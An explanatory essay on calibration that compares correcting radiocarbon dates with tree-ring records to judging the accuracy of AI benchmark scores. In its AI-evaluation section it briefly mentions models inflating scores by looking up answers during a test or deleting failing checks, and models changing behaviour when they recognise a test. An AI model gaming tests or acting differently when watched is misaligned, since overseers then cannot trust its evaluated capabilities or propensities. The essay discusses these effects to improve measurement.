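# Calibrating a Measurement Against an Independent Record: Radiocarbon, Tree Rings and AI Evaluation Scores

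## What calibration means, and how radiocarbon dating and AI evaluation produce their numbers

Radiocarbon dating estimates the age of wood, bone, charcoal and other once-living material from the amount of carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon, left in it. Willard Libby and colleagues developed it at the University of Chicago in the late 1940s. For about two decades archaeologists mostly accepted its results without correction, although many of the dates for early prehistory were centuries too young. They learned the size of the error only when scientists measured the carbon-14 in wood whose age was already known from counting tree rings, a method that doesn't depend on carbon-14. Researchers used the comparison to correct radiocarbon dates, and they have been refining the correction ever since.

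People who test AI systems have a related problem. An evaluation produces a score, such as 62% of tasks solved, and companies and regulators rely on such scores when deciding whether to deploy or certify a system. Usually, nobody knows how accurately the score measures the property they care about. Whether a correction like the one used in radiocarbon dating could help depends on what calibration requires and how each kind of number is produced.

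### Calibration, reference records and independence

JCGM, the international committee that maintains the standard vocabulary of measurement, defines calibration as an operation in two steps. The first is to measure standards of known value and record the instrument's reading for each, with the uncertainties in both the values and the readings. The second is to use that relation in reverse, to convert a later reading from an unknown object into a value. For example, if a thermometer reads 2 degrees in melting ice and 102 in boiling water at sea level, the rule is to subtract 2 from each reading. Changing the instrument itself is a separate operation, which metrologists call adjustment.

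The known cases, whose true values were established without the instrument being calibrated, make up a reference record. The record is useful only if it is independent, meaning that it does not share the instrument's sources of error. Two radiocarbon laboratories that date the same roof beam check each other's chemistry and counting, but if both rely on the same false assumption about the ancient atmosphere, their agreement won't reveal the error. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, describes the equivalent problem in AI testing, where several graders score an AI model's conversations with a simulated customer. If the simulated customer behaves unlike real ones, the graders can agree perfectly about a conversation that no real customer would have had.

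What the graders have in that case is precision without accuracy. Precision, in JCGM's *measurement precision* entry, is the closeness of agreement between repeated measurements of the same or similar objects. Accuracy, in JCGM's *measurement accuracy* entry, is the closeness of a measured value to the true one. Suppose that a log is known to be 5,000 years old and that two laboratories date it three times each (the figures are invented):

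| | Results, in years | Average | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory A | 4,390; 4,400; 4,410 | 4,400 | 600 too young |
| Laboratory B | 4,700; 5,000; 5,300 | 5,000 | none |

Laboratory A is precise but inaccurate. Someone who saw only the results, without the log's true age, would trust A, and further measurements would strengthen that trust because they would keep clustering tightly around 4,400. A lacks trueness, which JCGM's *measurement trueness* entry defines as the closeness of the average of infinitely many repeated measurements to a reference value. Trueness is reduced by systematic error, which repetition does not average away. The scatter in B's results is random error, which anyone can estimate by measuring again, whereas detecting systematic error requires a reference.

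Once the log's age is known, though, A becomes the better laboratory. After adding 600 years, each of its results is within 10 years of the true age, while B can improve only by averaging more measurements. So a precise instrument with a stable error is well worth calibrating. But one log fixes the correction at only one age. A's error might be 600 years at that age and 100 at another. The error in radiocarbon dating does vary with age, which is why the correction took the form of a curve.

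Forecasters and machine-learning researchers use the word calibration in a different sense, to mean that stated confidence matches how often the forecaster is right. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events she gave a 70% chance happen. An AI model can do well by this standard, giving low confidence to most of the answers it gets wrong, even if the test that scores it is a poor measure of its ability, and correcting the model's stated confidence would not improve the test.

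### From carbon-14 to an age

Cosmic rays release neutrons when they strike the upper atmosphere. A neutron that hits the nucleus of a nitrogen atom can knock out a proton, turning the atom into carbon-14. The carbon-14 combines with oxygen to form carbon dioxide, plants take it up by photosynthesis, and animals get it by eating plants. Living things on land therefore carry roughly the same proportion of carbon-14 as the air, a little over one carbon atom in a trillion. When an organism dies, it stops taking in carbon-14. The carbon-14 already in its tissue keeps decaying into nitrogen, and half of what remains decays about every 5,700 years.

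A laboratory measures what is left. Libby's generation counted the individual decays, and since the late 1970s an accelerator mass spectrometer has allowed laboratories to count the atoms themselves. Either way, they express the result as a ratio, F, of the sample's carbon-14 level to that of a modern standard. The standard is 95% of the activity that a particular batch of oxalic acid, held by the US National Bureau of Standards, had in 1950, a figure that scientists based on wood grown in 1890. Stuiver and Polach (1977), in *Reporting of 14C Data*, set out the conversion into years:

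age = −8033 × ln F

The formula is the law of radioactive decay solved for time. After t years, the fraction of carbon-14 atoms remaining is e^(−t/τ), where τ is the average life of an atom, equal to the half-life divided by ln 2. Libby's half-life of 5,568 years gives a τ of 8,033 years. If a sample has half the standard's carbon-14, then F = 0.5, ln F = −0.693, and its calculated age is 5,568 years, or one half-life. A sample with a quarter of the standard's carbon-14 has a calculated age of two half-lives, or 11,136 years.

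Now suppose the laboratory's reading is 1% too high, 0.505 where it should have been 0.5. The age drops to 5,488 years, a shift of 80. It would have been 80 years for a much older or younger sample too, because the logarithm turns a given percentage error in F into a fixed number of years. (The percentage has to be of F itself. In very old samples F is tiny, and a trace of modern carbon can raise it by far more than 1%.)

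The result is a radiocarbon age, which laboratories report in years BP, "before present", with the present fixed at 1950. Sample and standard lose carbon-14 at the same rate, so their ratio, and therefore the age, is the same whatever the year of measurement. Plants absorb the lighter forms of carbon slightly more readily than the heavier ones, to a degree that depends on the kind of plant. Under Stuiver and Polach's conventions, laboratories therefore also measure or estimate carbon-13 and convert every result to what average wood would have given. Sea shells need another correction, because seawater contains old carbon from the deep ocean. Stuiver and Polach asked laboratories to report that correction separately and always to give the conventional age without it, which lets anyone with a better correction later start again from that age.

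One convention in radiocarbon dating is to use a half-life that is known to be wrong. By 1962 the best estimate was 5,730 ± 40 years, but a conference in Cambridge kept the older value. An *Editorial Statement* in the journal *Radiocarbon* explained that this allowed time for more study before anyone republished all the existing dates, and that readers could meanwhile correct the dates by multiplying them by 1.03. Laboratories still use the old value. It does little harm because tree rings dated with the same formula also come out 3% too young, so the error cancels when a sample is compared with a ring.

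The assumption that did the damage was a constant atmosphere. Stuiver and Polach state it openly as part of the definition of a radiocarbon age: the air held the same level of carbon-14 "in all past times". The modern standard stands in for the air in which the organism lived. If that air actually held A times the standard level, then, leaving the half-life aside,

radiocarbon age = true age − 8033 × ln A

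If the ancient air had 5% more carbon-14, A is 1.05 and the calculated age is about 390 years too young. Measuring the sample alone does not reveal this error. A high reading may mean that the organism died recently or that it lived in air rich in carbon-14, and one measurement is not enough to determine both the age and A. For wood of known age, A is the only unknown, so the same equation can be solved for it.

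The ± figure printed after a radiocarbon age does not cover the problem either. Under Stuiver and Polach's rules, it reflects the number of counts and the inaccuracies of the laboratory's own procedure, and excludes even the uncertainty of the half-life. It mostly describes precision. Bronk Ramsey (2023), in *Radiocarbon Calibration*, reports that the earliest measurements had uncertainties of 5 to 10%. Five per cent is about 400 years, which is wide enough that departures from a constant level of atmospheric radiocarbon become visible only in samples older than about 5,000 years. Libby's first checks against objects of known age therefore came out well, and they were correct within their margins. By 1955 the best measurements had an uncertainty of around half a per cent, or 40 years. Errors of a size that the early margins had covered now lay well outside the quoted uncertainty, and Bronk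 Ramsey finds it surprising, with hindsight, that people kept taking uncalibrated dates at face value.

### Tree rings as a second timeline

In temperate climates a tree usually adds one ring of wood a year, just under the bark. The ring is wide after a good growing season and narrow after a drought, so trees that grow through the same weather in the same region share a pattern of wide and narrow rings. Dendrochronologists, the specialists in tree-ring dating, start with a living tree, whose outermost ring belongs to a known year, and count inwards. They then match the pattern of its inner rings to the outer rings of an older timber, such as a beam or a trunk from a bog, which extends the count back beyond the living tree's first year. Still older timbers extend it further. Because a tree can add two rings in some years and none in others, they compare and average many trees. A sequence that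 is internally consistent but overlaps with no dated wood is called a floating chronology, because its rings are in order but nobody can assign them calendar years. The finished timeline is suitable for calibrating radiocarbon because the count uses ring widths and not carbon-14, and because only the outermost ring takes in new carbon, so each ring preserves carbon from the air of the year in which it grew.

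### How an AI evaluation produces a score

*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US standards institute NIST, calls these evaluations "a common measurement instrument". A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The most useful description of how a benchmark works in practice is in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside testers by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union.

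Evaluators choose the tasks, the wording of the prompt and the tools the model may use. They also decide how much the model may reason before answering and whether its safety filters are on. They usually run each task several times, because a model gives different outputs to the same prompt. A grader then decides whether each output counts as a success. The grader may be a program that compares the output with a stored answer, a second AI model that follows a written marking scheme, or a person. Finally, the evaluators combine the results into one score.

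Even this last step can change the score considerably. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each task on any one attempt, and it gets five independent attempts. The average success rate is 30%. If a task counts as solved when at least one attempt succeeds (a rule known as pass@5), the expected score is 83%. If at least three of the five attempts must succeed, the expected score is 16%. All three are legitimate summaries of the same outputs, but they measure different things about the model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore wants evaluators to publish the rule with the score. It also wants them to record the prompts, the settings and the company that served the model, because the same model can perform differently across providers.

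Evaluators should also report a margin of error, and the parallel with Laboratory A is close here. A score of 30% on 100 tasks drawn at random, with one attempt at each, has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. With 10,000 tasks, the standard error falls to about half a point. Adding tasks does not correct a score that is too high because the model's training data contained the answers, or because the model found them online during the test or deleted the checks its program was failing. It also does not correct a score that is too low because the prompt suits the model badly.

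Caban reports a case from a review of ten benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of one set of airline-booking tasks. Radiocarbon laboratories routinely guard against this kind of error by measuring a blank, a sample so old that it has no carbon-14 left, and subtracting whatever the instrument registers. A do-nothing agent is a blank for a benchmark. It is easy to run, but it catches only one kind of fault.

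Caban also argues that faults multiply along the chain. If the choice of tasks loses 30% of the valid signal, the simulated users 20% and the grading 25%, then 42% of the signal remains (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75). Caban offers this as a heuristic, not a theorem, and it is best read that way, because nobody can measure "valid signal" and faults can partly offset each other. For example, an over-generous grader can partly make up for a bad prompt, so the final score may be nearly right even though both are faulty. The multiplication still illustrates that a well-checked grader cannot make up for badly chosen tasks.

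The score described so far measures capability, meaning what a model can do. Other evaluations measure propensity, meaning what a model tends to do, such as how often it deceives a user when it has the opportunity. The difference affects nearly every choice above. To measure capability, evaluators look for the conditions under which the model performs best, and may rewrite prompts until it stops refusing. A genuine success under those conditions shows that the ability exists, while a failure may only mean that nobody found the right prompt. In a propensity evaluation, rewriting the prompt until the refusals stop would eliminate the behaviour being studied. A propensity score is a rate over a set of situations, so it depends on which situations the evaluators chose and how closely they resemble ordinary use. It is also more exposed to evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is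 being tested, which has no equivalent in the dating of a piece of wood. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that behaviour may shift when something in the prompt hints at a test, and that a model may pick up the hint without mentioning it in its output.

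## Finding the error in radiocarbon dates and building the tree-ring timeline

### The Curve of Knowns

Before using radiocarbon on prehistoric finds, Libby's group tested it on wood whose age they already knew. Arnold and Libby (1949), in *Age Determinations by Radiocarbon Content*, plotted the results on a graph that became famous as the Curve of Knowns. The curve showed how much carbon-14 wood of each age should contain, given the half-life and assuming the atmosphere had never changed. The points were measurements of wood from two trees and from a coffin, a palace, a boat and two royal tombs.

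| Wood | Basis of the known age | Known age, in years | Radiocarbon result, in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Douglas fir from Broken Flute Cave, Arizona | Tree rings | 1,372 ± 50 | 1,100 ± 150 |
| Egyptian coffin | Artistic style | 2,149 ± 150 | 2,300 ± 450 |
| Palace floor at Tayinat, a Syro-Hittite site | Fragment of a Corinthian flask, historical evidence | 2,624 ± 50 | 2,600 ± 150 |
| Giant sequoia from California, felled in 1874 | Tree rings | 2,928 ± 52 | 3,005 ± 165 |
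| Funerary boat of the pharaoh Sesostris III | Egyptian history | 3,792 ± 50 | 3,700 ± 400 |
| Tombs of the pharaohs Zoser and Sneferu | Egyptian history | 4,600 ± 75 | 4,750 ± 250 |

Five of the six results agreed with the known age within their margins of error. The date for the Douglas fir was 272 years too young. Arnold and Libby attributed this to chance, since about a third of measurements should miss by more than one standard deviation. They concluded that the assumption of constant cosmic radiation was "probably justified" for wood up to 4,600 years old.

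The margins of error were too wide for the test to detect the error in radiocarbon dates. Two measurements of the wood from Zoser's tomb came out about 550 years apart. Averaging them with three from Sneferu's tomb reduced the margin to 250 years, but about one such average in twenty would still be off by more than 500 years by chance alone. Later work showed that wood of this age should come out several centuries too young, whereas Arnold and Libby's result was 150 years too old. They used a half-life of 5,720 years, longer than the 5,568 that became the convention, which added about 125 years to the age of the oldest samples and concealed part of the error. The known samples also went back only 4,600 years, and by Bronk Ramsey's comparison the error becomes larger than such margins beyond about 5,000 years.

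Because carbon-14 builds up over thousands of years, Arnold and Libby also took the agreement at 4,600 years to mean that cosmic rays had stayed constant to within about 10% for up to 20,000 years. But even a 10% difference matters for dating, since air with 10% more carbon-14 makes a sample look about 770 years too young. For periods before 5,000 years ago, where no accepted dates existed, they planned to check whether samples from eleven archaeological and geological problems were consistent with each other. This check could expose a contaminated sample, but not an error in the assumed level of carbon-14 in the atmosphere, which would affect all the samples.

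### The first deviations

Hessel de Vries, who ran the radiocarbon laboratory at Groningen, could measure more precisely. In 1958 he reported that the carbon-14 level of the air, measured from tree rings of known age, had varied by up to 1% over the previous 400 years. Reimer (2021), in *Evolution of Radiocarbon Calibration*, calls this the first convincing demonstration that the level had not been constant. A 1% variation shifts a date by 80 years. According to Suess (1986), in *Secular Variations of Cosmogenic 14C on Earth*, Libby thought that variations of this size lay within the experimental error and suggested that de Vries's tree-ring dates might be wrong. Hans Suess, a chemist at La Jolla in California who was on the other side of the dispute, adds that Libby's opinion discouraged American researchers from following up the work and made it hard to fund.

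Other laboratories could use another tree to test whether de Vries's result came from a fault in his laboratory or his trees. Willis, Tauber and Munnich (1960), in *Variations in the Atmospheric Radiocarbon Concentration over the Past 1300 Years*, did this at Cambridge, Copenhagen and Heidelberg. They used a section of giant sequoia from a museum collection in Cambridge, whose rings had been counted soon after the tree was felled, and drilled 25 samples at 50-year intervals, from AD 659 to AD 1859. They divided each sample among the three laboratories. Each laboratory first measured every third sample and then checked some of the others' results. After allowing for the decay since each ring grew, they compared its carbon-14 with that of the 1859 ring. If the atmosphere's carbon-14 level had been constant, every difference should have been zero, apart from measurement error.

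The rings from after about 1200 averaged 1.0% above the 1859 level, and the earlier ones 0.3% below it. Over the last 300 years, the results roughly matched de Vries's. The experiment was close to the instruments' limits, though, so the general pattern was more reliable than any single point. For the ring of 1509, Copenhagen and Heidelberg found +2.3% and +2.1%, but for the ring of 809, Cambridge found −1.7% and Heidelberg +0.9%, a difference equivalent to about 200 years.

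Willis and colleagues concluded that the assumptions of radiocarbon dating held to about 1.5%, or 120 years, over the past 1,200 years. They expected an error of this size to matter little for older samples, which would have been true if carbon-14 levels in the air had varied no more in earlier times. The tree was too young to test this. In the same year, a laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania reported significant deviations in tree rings from 1297 and 1925 BC. By then, Suess's laboratory had found that carbon-14 levels rose steadily with age through the first and second millennia BC, so radiocarbon dates for samples from before Christ were generally too young.

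Egyptian objects provided similar evidence, with radiocarbon dates centuries younger than the historical ones. Historians date the early dynasties by adding up the lengths of reigns and tying the total to a few ancient astronomical observations. Libby again suspected the reference dates rather than the radiocarbon dates. In a 1963 *Science* article, quoted in *The Pitfalls of Radiocarbon Dating*, an essay critical of the method, he suggested that the historical dates might be "perhaps 5 centuries too old at 5000 years ago". He listed the Egyptian samples separately from the others because Egyptian chronology was "interlocking and subject to possible systematic errors".

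This was a reasonable argument. If historians have given one dynasty a century too many, everything they date by counting back through that dynasty is a century too old, so fifty Egyptian objects are not fifty independent checks. The disagreement alone could not show which method was wrong, but a long tree-ring record could help, because ring counts depend on neither king lists nor carbon-14. When researchers used tree rings to correct the Egyptian radiocarbon dates for 3000 to 1800 BC, the results did not differ significantly from the historical dates, although the uncertainties were too large for a close comparison. *Radiocarbon-Based Chronology for Dynastic Egypt* (2010) made a much finer comparison by combining 211 measurements of short-lived plants with the recorded lengths of reigns. The remaining offset in the Nile Valley was 19 radiocarbon years, probably because the plants there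 grew at a different time of year. Libby had suspected the reference in both disputes, but the larger error each time was in radiocarbon.

### Building the bristlecone pine chronology

The first tree-ring record long enough to show the full size of the error came from the White Mountains of east-central California. Edmund Schulman of the University of Arizona became interested in the bristlecone pines there in 1953, according to *Dendrochronology of Bristlecone Pine* (Ferguson and Graybill, 1985). After Schulman's death, his colleague Wesley Ferguson led the work for almost three decades.

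Bristlecone pines can live for nearly 5,000 years, and their dead wood lasts even longer. Hughes et al. (2002) explain that the wood is resinous and has very narrow rings, and that the mountains are cool and dry for much of the year. A dead tree can stand for millennia, and its wood may then last several thousand years on the ground. At one site, Methuselah Walk, researchers have sampled many hundreds of living trees, standing dead trunks and fallen logs, and the oldest pieces come from trees that were alive 11,000 years ago. Ferguson extended Schulman's chronology further back by matching ring patterns from one piece of this dead wood to the next.

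Counting the rings of a single tree would not have been enough. High-altitude bristlecones seldom form false rings, which are extra rings within a year, but in a bad year they may add no ring on part or all of the trunk. *An Ancient Bristlecone Pine Stand in Eastern Nevada* (Currey, 1965) describes a tree whose rings averaged 0.47 millimetres wide. Currey could easily distinguish them under a microscope, but thought some years were probably missing. The local chronology was not yet good enough to identify the missing years, so he could only allow for them when he estimated that the tree had begun growing about 4,900 years earlier.

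Dendrochronologists find such gaps by comparing trees. Suppose nine trees have very narrow rings in the same four drought years, and the intervals between these years are 7, 5 and 9 years. In a tenth tree, the intervals are 7, 5 and 8. The tenth tree is probably missing a ring between the third and fourth droughts, and comparing the rings in between usually shows where. If its last interval were 10, the likely cause would be a false ring. Dendrochronologists then add or remove a year so that the tree lines up with the others. Because they count backwards from the present, a single unnoticed missing ring makes every older ring appear one year too young.

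The comparison works only where enough trees overlap. If only one or two trees cover a century, a gap in one is hard to tell from an extra ring in the other. Ferguson (1968) reports in *Dendrochronology of Bristlecone Pine* that he was strengthening parts of the chronology so that each part included a similar number of trees. By June 1968, his group had prepared 426 dated samples for radiocarbon measurement. A typical sample contained ten years of growth and weighed 20 grams, because the instruments of the time needed a lot of carbon. Ferguson supplied dated wood to laboratories in Arizona, Pennsylvania and La Jolla. By 1969 his dated wood reached back to 5400 BC, which gave Suess the material for an early calibration curve.

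Some evidence suggested that the chronology was sound. Valmore LaMarche and Charles Stockton, also at Arizona, built a second long series independently of Ferguson's to study climate. Suess reported in 1986 that his laboratory had measured some 700 of Ferguson's samples, many twice, and found no sign of error in the tree-ring sequence. But ten-year blocks of wood could reveal only large errors. If Ferguson had been wrong by one year, nine of the ten rings in each block would still have been correct, and the change in carbon-14 would have been far too small to measure.

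### The Irish and German oaks

For several years, the calibration of the early millennia depended mainly on one kind of tree, the bristlecone pine, from one small region. European dendrochronologists built oak chronologies that could test it. A group in Belfast used oaks preserved in Irish bogs, partly to answer questions that the bristlecone measurements had raised. Several German groups used timber from historical and archaeological sites and oaks that floods had buried in river gravel.

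No single oak covered thousands of years. A chronology made from oaks needs many more joins than one made from bristlecones, and few trees survive from some periods, so long sections remained floating for years. Reimer reports that the Belfast group first gave one old section a provisional position, around 3535 to 1810 BC, by comparing its carbon-14 with that of the bristlecones.

In 1982, when the Irish and German groups compared their chronologies, the ring patterns clearly matched, but the calendar dates differed by 71 years. Carbon-14 measurements of the German wood then showed that its dates differed by about 70 years from those of the bristlecones, which suggested that the error was in the German chronology. Dendrochronologists traced it to a join before 550 BC, where the chronology relied on a sequence from a single site that its builder had misdated. They published a corrected European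 oak chronology in 1984, reaching back to 5289 BC. A separate group at Göttingen had just finished its own oak chronology without the mistake, and its dates agreed with the corrected ones.

Comparing the rings revealed the discrepancy. Radiocarbon then indicated which chronology to examine first, and re-examining the joins explained the discrepancy.

### The missing 41 years and the 54-year shift

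The longest German chronology, built by Bernd Becker at the University of Hohenheim in Stuttgart, contained two more errors. After Becker died in 1994, his colleagues checked every sample in it, remeasured the doubtful ones and removed trees whose growth had been disturbed by insects. *Revisions and Extension of the Hohenheim Oak and Pine Chronologies* (Spurk, Friedrich and colleagues, 1998) describes what they found.

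A comparison of the Hohenheim and Göttingen oaks revealed one error. The two chronologies agreed back to 5242 BC, but before that they were 41 years apart. Two Hohenheim samples, Sand 29 and Sand 33, had been measured wrongly, so the published chronology left out 41 years of growth. Spurk and colleagues measured the samples again and rebuilt the older part of the chronology without using the Göttingen data. They then found wood from the missing years in their own collection, which nobody had been able to date before. With these rings in place, the two chronologies matched back to 7197 BC, where Göttingen's dated wood ended. A floating Göttingen sequence extended the agreement to 7736 BC.

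Rebuilding the section separately was important because the agreement would have proved nothing if the Hohenheim group had simply moved their dates by 41 years to match Göttingen's. Even so, the two chronologies were not fully independent, because most of the wood in both came from the bed of the River Main near Bamberg. Separate teams were unlikely to make the same measuring mistake, but comparing their chronologies might not reveal a disturbance that affected all the oaks along the river.

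The group found the other error, at a weak join near 7800 BC, by rechecking its own samples. The older section overlapped the younger one by only 35 years, and few trees covered the overlap. Becker had tried to strengthen the join with another tree, but his colleagues found that match unconvincing and removed the tree, which left the older section floating. They later found four trees that together covered 210 years and matched the sections on both sides if the older section moved back 54 years. The 41 missing years also affected everything before 5242 BC, so the oldest oaks were 95 years older than the published chronology had them.

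A short overlap is risky because unrelated trees can match by luck. One measure of a match is the percentage of years in which both series change in the same direction, from a wider ring to a narrower one or the reverse. Unrelated series agree in about half of all years. The match between the four new trees and the younger section scored 68%. Over an overlap of 35 years, luck alone produces a score that high about once in fifty tries, so someone who tests 200 possible positions can expect about four false matches. With 100 years of overlap, the expected number is 0.04. (This treats each year as a coin toss, which real tree rings only roughly resemble.)

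Because of these errors, the calibration curve published in 1993 was off by 41 years for dates before 5242 BC and by 95 years for dates before 7792 BC. Laboratories had measured the carbon-14 in these oaks correctly, but researchers had assigned the results to the wrong calendar years, so more precise radiocarbon measurements would not have corrected the curve.

### Whether the dating was circular

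Researchers used radiocarbon to help place some of the calibration wood in the tree-ring timeline. This appears to break the rule that a reference record must be independent of the instrument it calibrates. The problem is more serious for some of this wood than for the rest.

The bristlecone record, which first showed the full size of the error, did not have this problem, because Ferguson dated the wood by matching rings all the way back from the present. After the repairs of the 1990s, ring matching alone also connected the German oaks from the present back to 8480 BC. Anyone who distrusts every use of radiocarbon in building the timeline can leave out all the wood placed with radiocarbon and still calibrate about the last 10,400 years.

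The objection does apply to floating sequences until someone finds the wood to connect them. *Extension of the Holocene Dendrochronology by the Preboreal Pine Series* (Becker and Kromer, 1986) reports that ring matching had by then dated the Hohenheim oaks back only to 4089 BC. Radiocarbon placed an older sequence of 3,181 years at about 7225 to 4045 BC.

The method behind such a placement is called wiggle-matching. Researchers measure the carbon-14 in a series of rings from the floating wood. Because they know exactly how many years separate the rings, they can slide the resulting pattern of rises and falls along the record from dated wood until the two fit best. The method assumes that trees growing in the same year took up nearly the same proportion of carbon-14. It does not repeat the original mistake of assuming that the level of carbon-14 in the atmosphere was constant, because it works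 only if that level varied.

But wood placed in this way cannot confirm the dates of the record used to place it. If that record is 40 years out, the newly placed wood will also be 40 years out, and the two will still agree. The wood can confirm the shape of the record, because researchers placing a sequence of 50 measurements choose only one number, the position of the whole sequence, and the measurements could still disagree with the dated wood. In 1979 Suess compared floating German oak with bristlecone pine and reported that their wiggles were the same size and occurred at the same time. The agreement in size and spacing was evidence that the wiggles existed, which some researchers doubted. The agreement in calendar date did not confirm the dates, since he had to choose a position for the oak before he could compare the two.

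Ring matches found later provide a check on the radiocarbon placements. The Hohenheim group also had a chronology of pines that grew just after the last ice age. In 1998 Spurk and colleagues joined it to the oak chronology by wiggle-matching, with an uncertainty of 20 years. An earlier attempt had failed partly because someone had mislabelled samples sent to the radiocarbon laboratory in Heidelberg, which distorted the pattern. By 2004 the group had matched the pine rings to the oak rings directly and found that the wiggle-matched position was 8 years off.

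A join within the pine chronology turned out worse. Trees around 9300 BC had grown so poorly that some formed no rings for three to five years in a row, and the match between the older and younger pines was weak. Spurk and colleagues called the match tentative but reported that radiocarbon measurements placed the join at exactly the same point. New trees later showed that the older section belonged 62 years further back, not counting the 8-year correction to the whole chronology. The ring match and the radiocarbon measurements were both weak evidence, and they had agreed on the wrong position. The danger in using radiocarbon to help build its own reference is that agreement with radiocarbon can make a doubtful ring match seem settled.

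### Sudden jumps in carbon-14 as a check

In 2012, Fusa Miyake and colleagues in Japan reported a sudden rise in carbon-14 in tree rings from AD 774 and 775, which made it possible to detect a dating error of a single year. The most widely accepted cause is a burst of high-energy particles from the Sun. The atmosphere mixes quickly, so trees all over the world should show the same rise. If dendrochronologists have overlooked one missing ring since 774, the rise will begin in the ring they labelled 775. If they have counted one false ring, it will begin in the ring they labelled 773.

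Büntgen, Wacker and colleagues (2018), in *Tree rings reveal globally coherent signature of cosmogenic radiocarbon events*, carried out this test on 44 tree-ring records from five continents, covering 27 species and sites from 42° south to 72° north. They measured carbon-14 in 484 rings. For 34 records, they used each ring from 770 to 780. The other ten records did not reach back that far, so the researchers used the rings from 990 to 1000, which contain a smaller jump in 993. The researchers who had built each chronology measured the ring widths again, marked the rings and sent the wood to Switzerland. A team there separated the rings with a scalpel, extracted the cellulose and measured the carbon-14 at a single laboratory in Zurich.

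In the Northern Hemisphere, the radiocarbon level rose by about 0.4% in 774, 0.95% in 775 and 0.2% in 776. A ring from 776 therefore has a radiocarbon age more than a century younger than a ring from 773. The jumps appeared in the expected years in all 44 records, and the test found no misdated published chronologies.

Büntgen and colleagues did find problems in individual trees. Samples of a ponderosa pine from Oregon, a Bosnian pine from Albania and a Norway spruce from the Italian Alps each lacked one ring. Outbreaks of pandora moth, whose caterpillars strip the needles, had probably stopped the Oregon tree from growing. None of these samples belonged to a published chronology at the time. They also found one-year inconsistencies in a Scots pine from northern Sweden and a kauri from New Zealand, although other samples from both places had the jumps in the right years. They concluded that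 chronologies built from many trees are accurate to the year, but that the dating of a single tree may not be.

The groups had volunteered and knew in which years the jumps should appear, so they may have had better chronologies than average or taken more care than usual. But they could not see the carbon-14 in the rings they marked, and it is hard to explain how so many separate counts could agree by accident. A more important limit is that a jump in 774 tests only the rings that grew after it, so it cannot reveal an error like the one at 5242 BC.

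That required older jumps. *Tree-rings reveal two strong solar proton events in 7176 and 5259 BCE* (Brehm, Christl and colleagues, 2022) reports two, each a rise of nearly 2%. German oaks and conifers from the eastern Alps both have the earlier jump in the ring for 7176 BC. This is good evidence for the repaired oak chronology, because an oak sequence that still lacked the 41 missing rings would have had the jump in 7135 BC. It does not test the 54-year shift, which affects only wood from before 7792 BC. Brehm and colleagues also used the 7176 BC jump to date an old floating section of bristlecone pine to within one or two years. The section overlaps the dated chronology too briefly for a secure ring match.

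The later jump revealed an error in the oldest of the long chronologies. It appeared in 5259 BC in trees from Ireland, the Alps and Russia, but in 5260 BC in the bristlecones. Brehm and colleagues considered several explanations. The bristlecone rings were less than half a millimetre wide, so the team might not have separated them cleanly. The bristlecones might have taken up carbon at a different time of year, or their chronology might contain a mistake in a period where no other bristlecone site was available as a check. By 2024 dendrochronologists had corrected the bristlecone master chronology, and *Absolute dating of the European Neolithic* (Maczkowski, Pearson and colleagues, 2024) moved the measurements forward by one year. The chronology had contained one year too many somewhere in the more than 7,000 years after the jump.

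Maczkowski and colleagues used the same jump to date Dispilio, a Neolithic lakeside village in northern Greece. They had built a 303-year floating chronology from its juniper posts, but no dated chronology in the region went back far enough to match it. They measured 115 single rings from four posts and found the jump in ring 184 of the chronology each time. That ring grew in 5259 BC, so the last one grew in 5140 BC. They also dated the same four posts by ordinary wiggle-matching against IntCal20, the current Northern Hemisphere calibration curve. The true felling date fell outside the 95% range for all four posts. Two estimates were about 15 to 20 years too old, and two were more than 40 years too young. IntCal20 has only 16 measurements for the century around the jump, and 14 of them come from blocks of 10 to 20 rings, which average out a sudden rise.

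## Making the calibration curve and converting a measurement into a date

### From paired measurements to a curve

A calibration curve starts as a long list of pairs, each giving the calendar age of some wood and its radiocarbon age. IntChron's *Sequoia_NP*, one of the records behind IntCal20, includes these three blocks of ten rings from sequoia wood:

| Middle of the block | Radiocarbon age, BP |
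|---|---|
| AD 245 | 1,781 ± 13 |
| AD 255 | 1,785 ± 15 |
| AD 265 | 1,708 ± 16 |

The two older blocks have almost the same radiocarbon age, although they grew ten years apart. Over the next ten years the radiocarbon age drops by 77 years, which is 67 more than it would have in a constant atmosphere. The carbon-14 in the air may have risen sharply around AD 260, or the laboratory may have measured one block a little too old and the next a little too young. With the record's error multiplier of 1.3, the uncertainty of the difference is about 29 years. Chance alone produces a discrepancy this large about once in fifty comparisons, and IntCal20 uses more than ten thousand tree-ring measurements, so some discrepancies of this size should occur by chance.

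Anyone drawing a curve through such points has to decide how closely to follow them. A line through every point makes measurement errors look like changes in the ancient atmosphere, while a very smooth line leaves out real changes.

### Suess's wiggles and Clark's statistics

Suess followed the points closely. In 1967 he published corrections for 4100 to 1500 BC, based on bristlecone pine, and by 1970 he had a curve from 5400 BC to the present. He drew it by hand, with many short rises and falls that became known as wiggles. He said he had drawn it with "cosmic schwung" (schwung is German for verve) to show its "most probable character". Reimer writes that this did not instil confidence. Archaeologists used the curve widely, but several radiocarbon specialists thought the wiggles were noise.

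In 1973 Roy Switsur averaged the correction tables from Arizona and Pennsylvania and got a much smoother curve. Its supporters liked that it gave a single calendar date for each measurement, whereas a wiggly curve can give several. Suess answered that "nature is not necessarily as simple as we would wish". He was right that a curve's convenience is not evidence about the atmosphere, but he still had to show that the wiggles in his own curve were more than measurement scatter.

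The statistician R. M. Clark tried to settle the question with an explicit method. He and the archaeologist Colin Renfrew had reviewed all the published curves and found every one statistically unsatisfactory. In 1975 Clark pooled the data, removing duplicates and some results not measured against the common standard. When more than one laboratory had dated the same rings, the results differed by more than the quoted errors allowed, because those errors generally covered only the counting of decays. Clark used the observed differences as his measure of error and fitted a spline, a smooth curve built from short sections. He chose the amount of smoothing by cross-validation, fitting the curve to part of the data and checking how well it predicted the rest.

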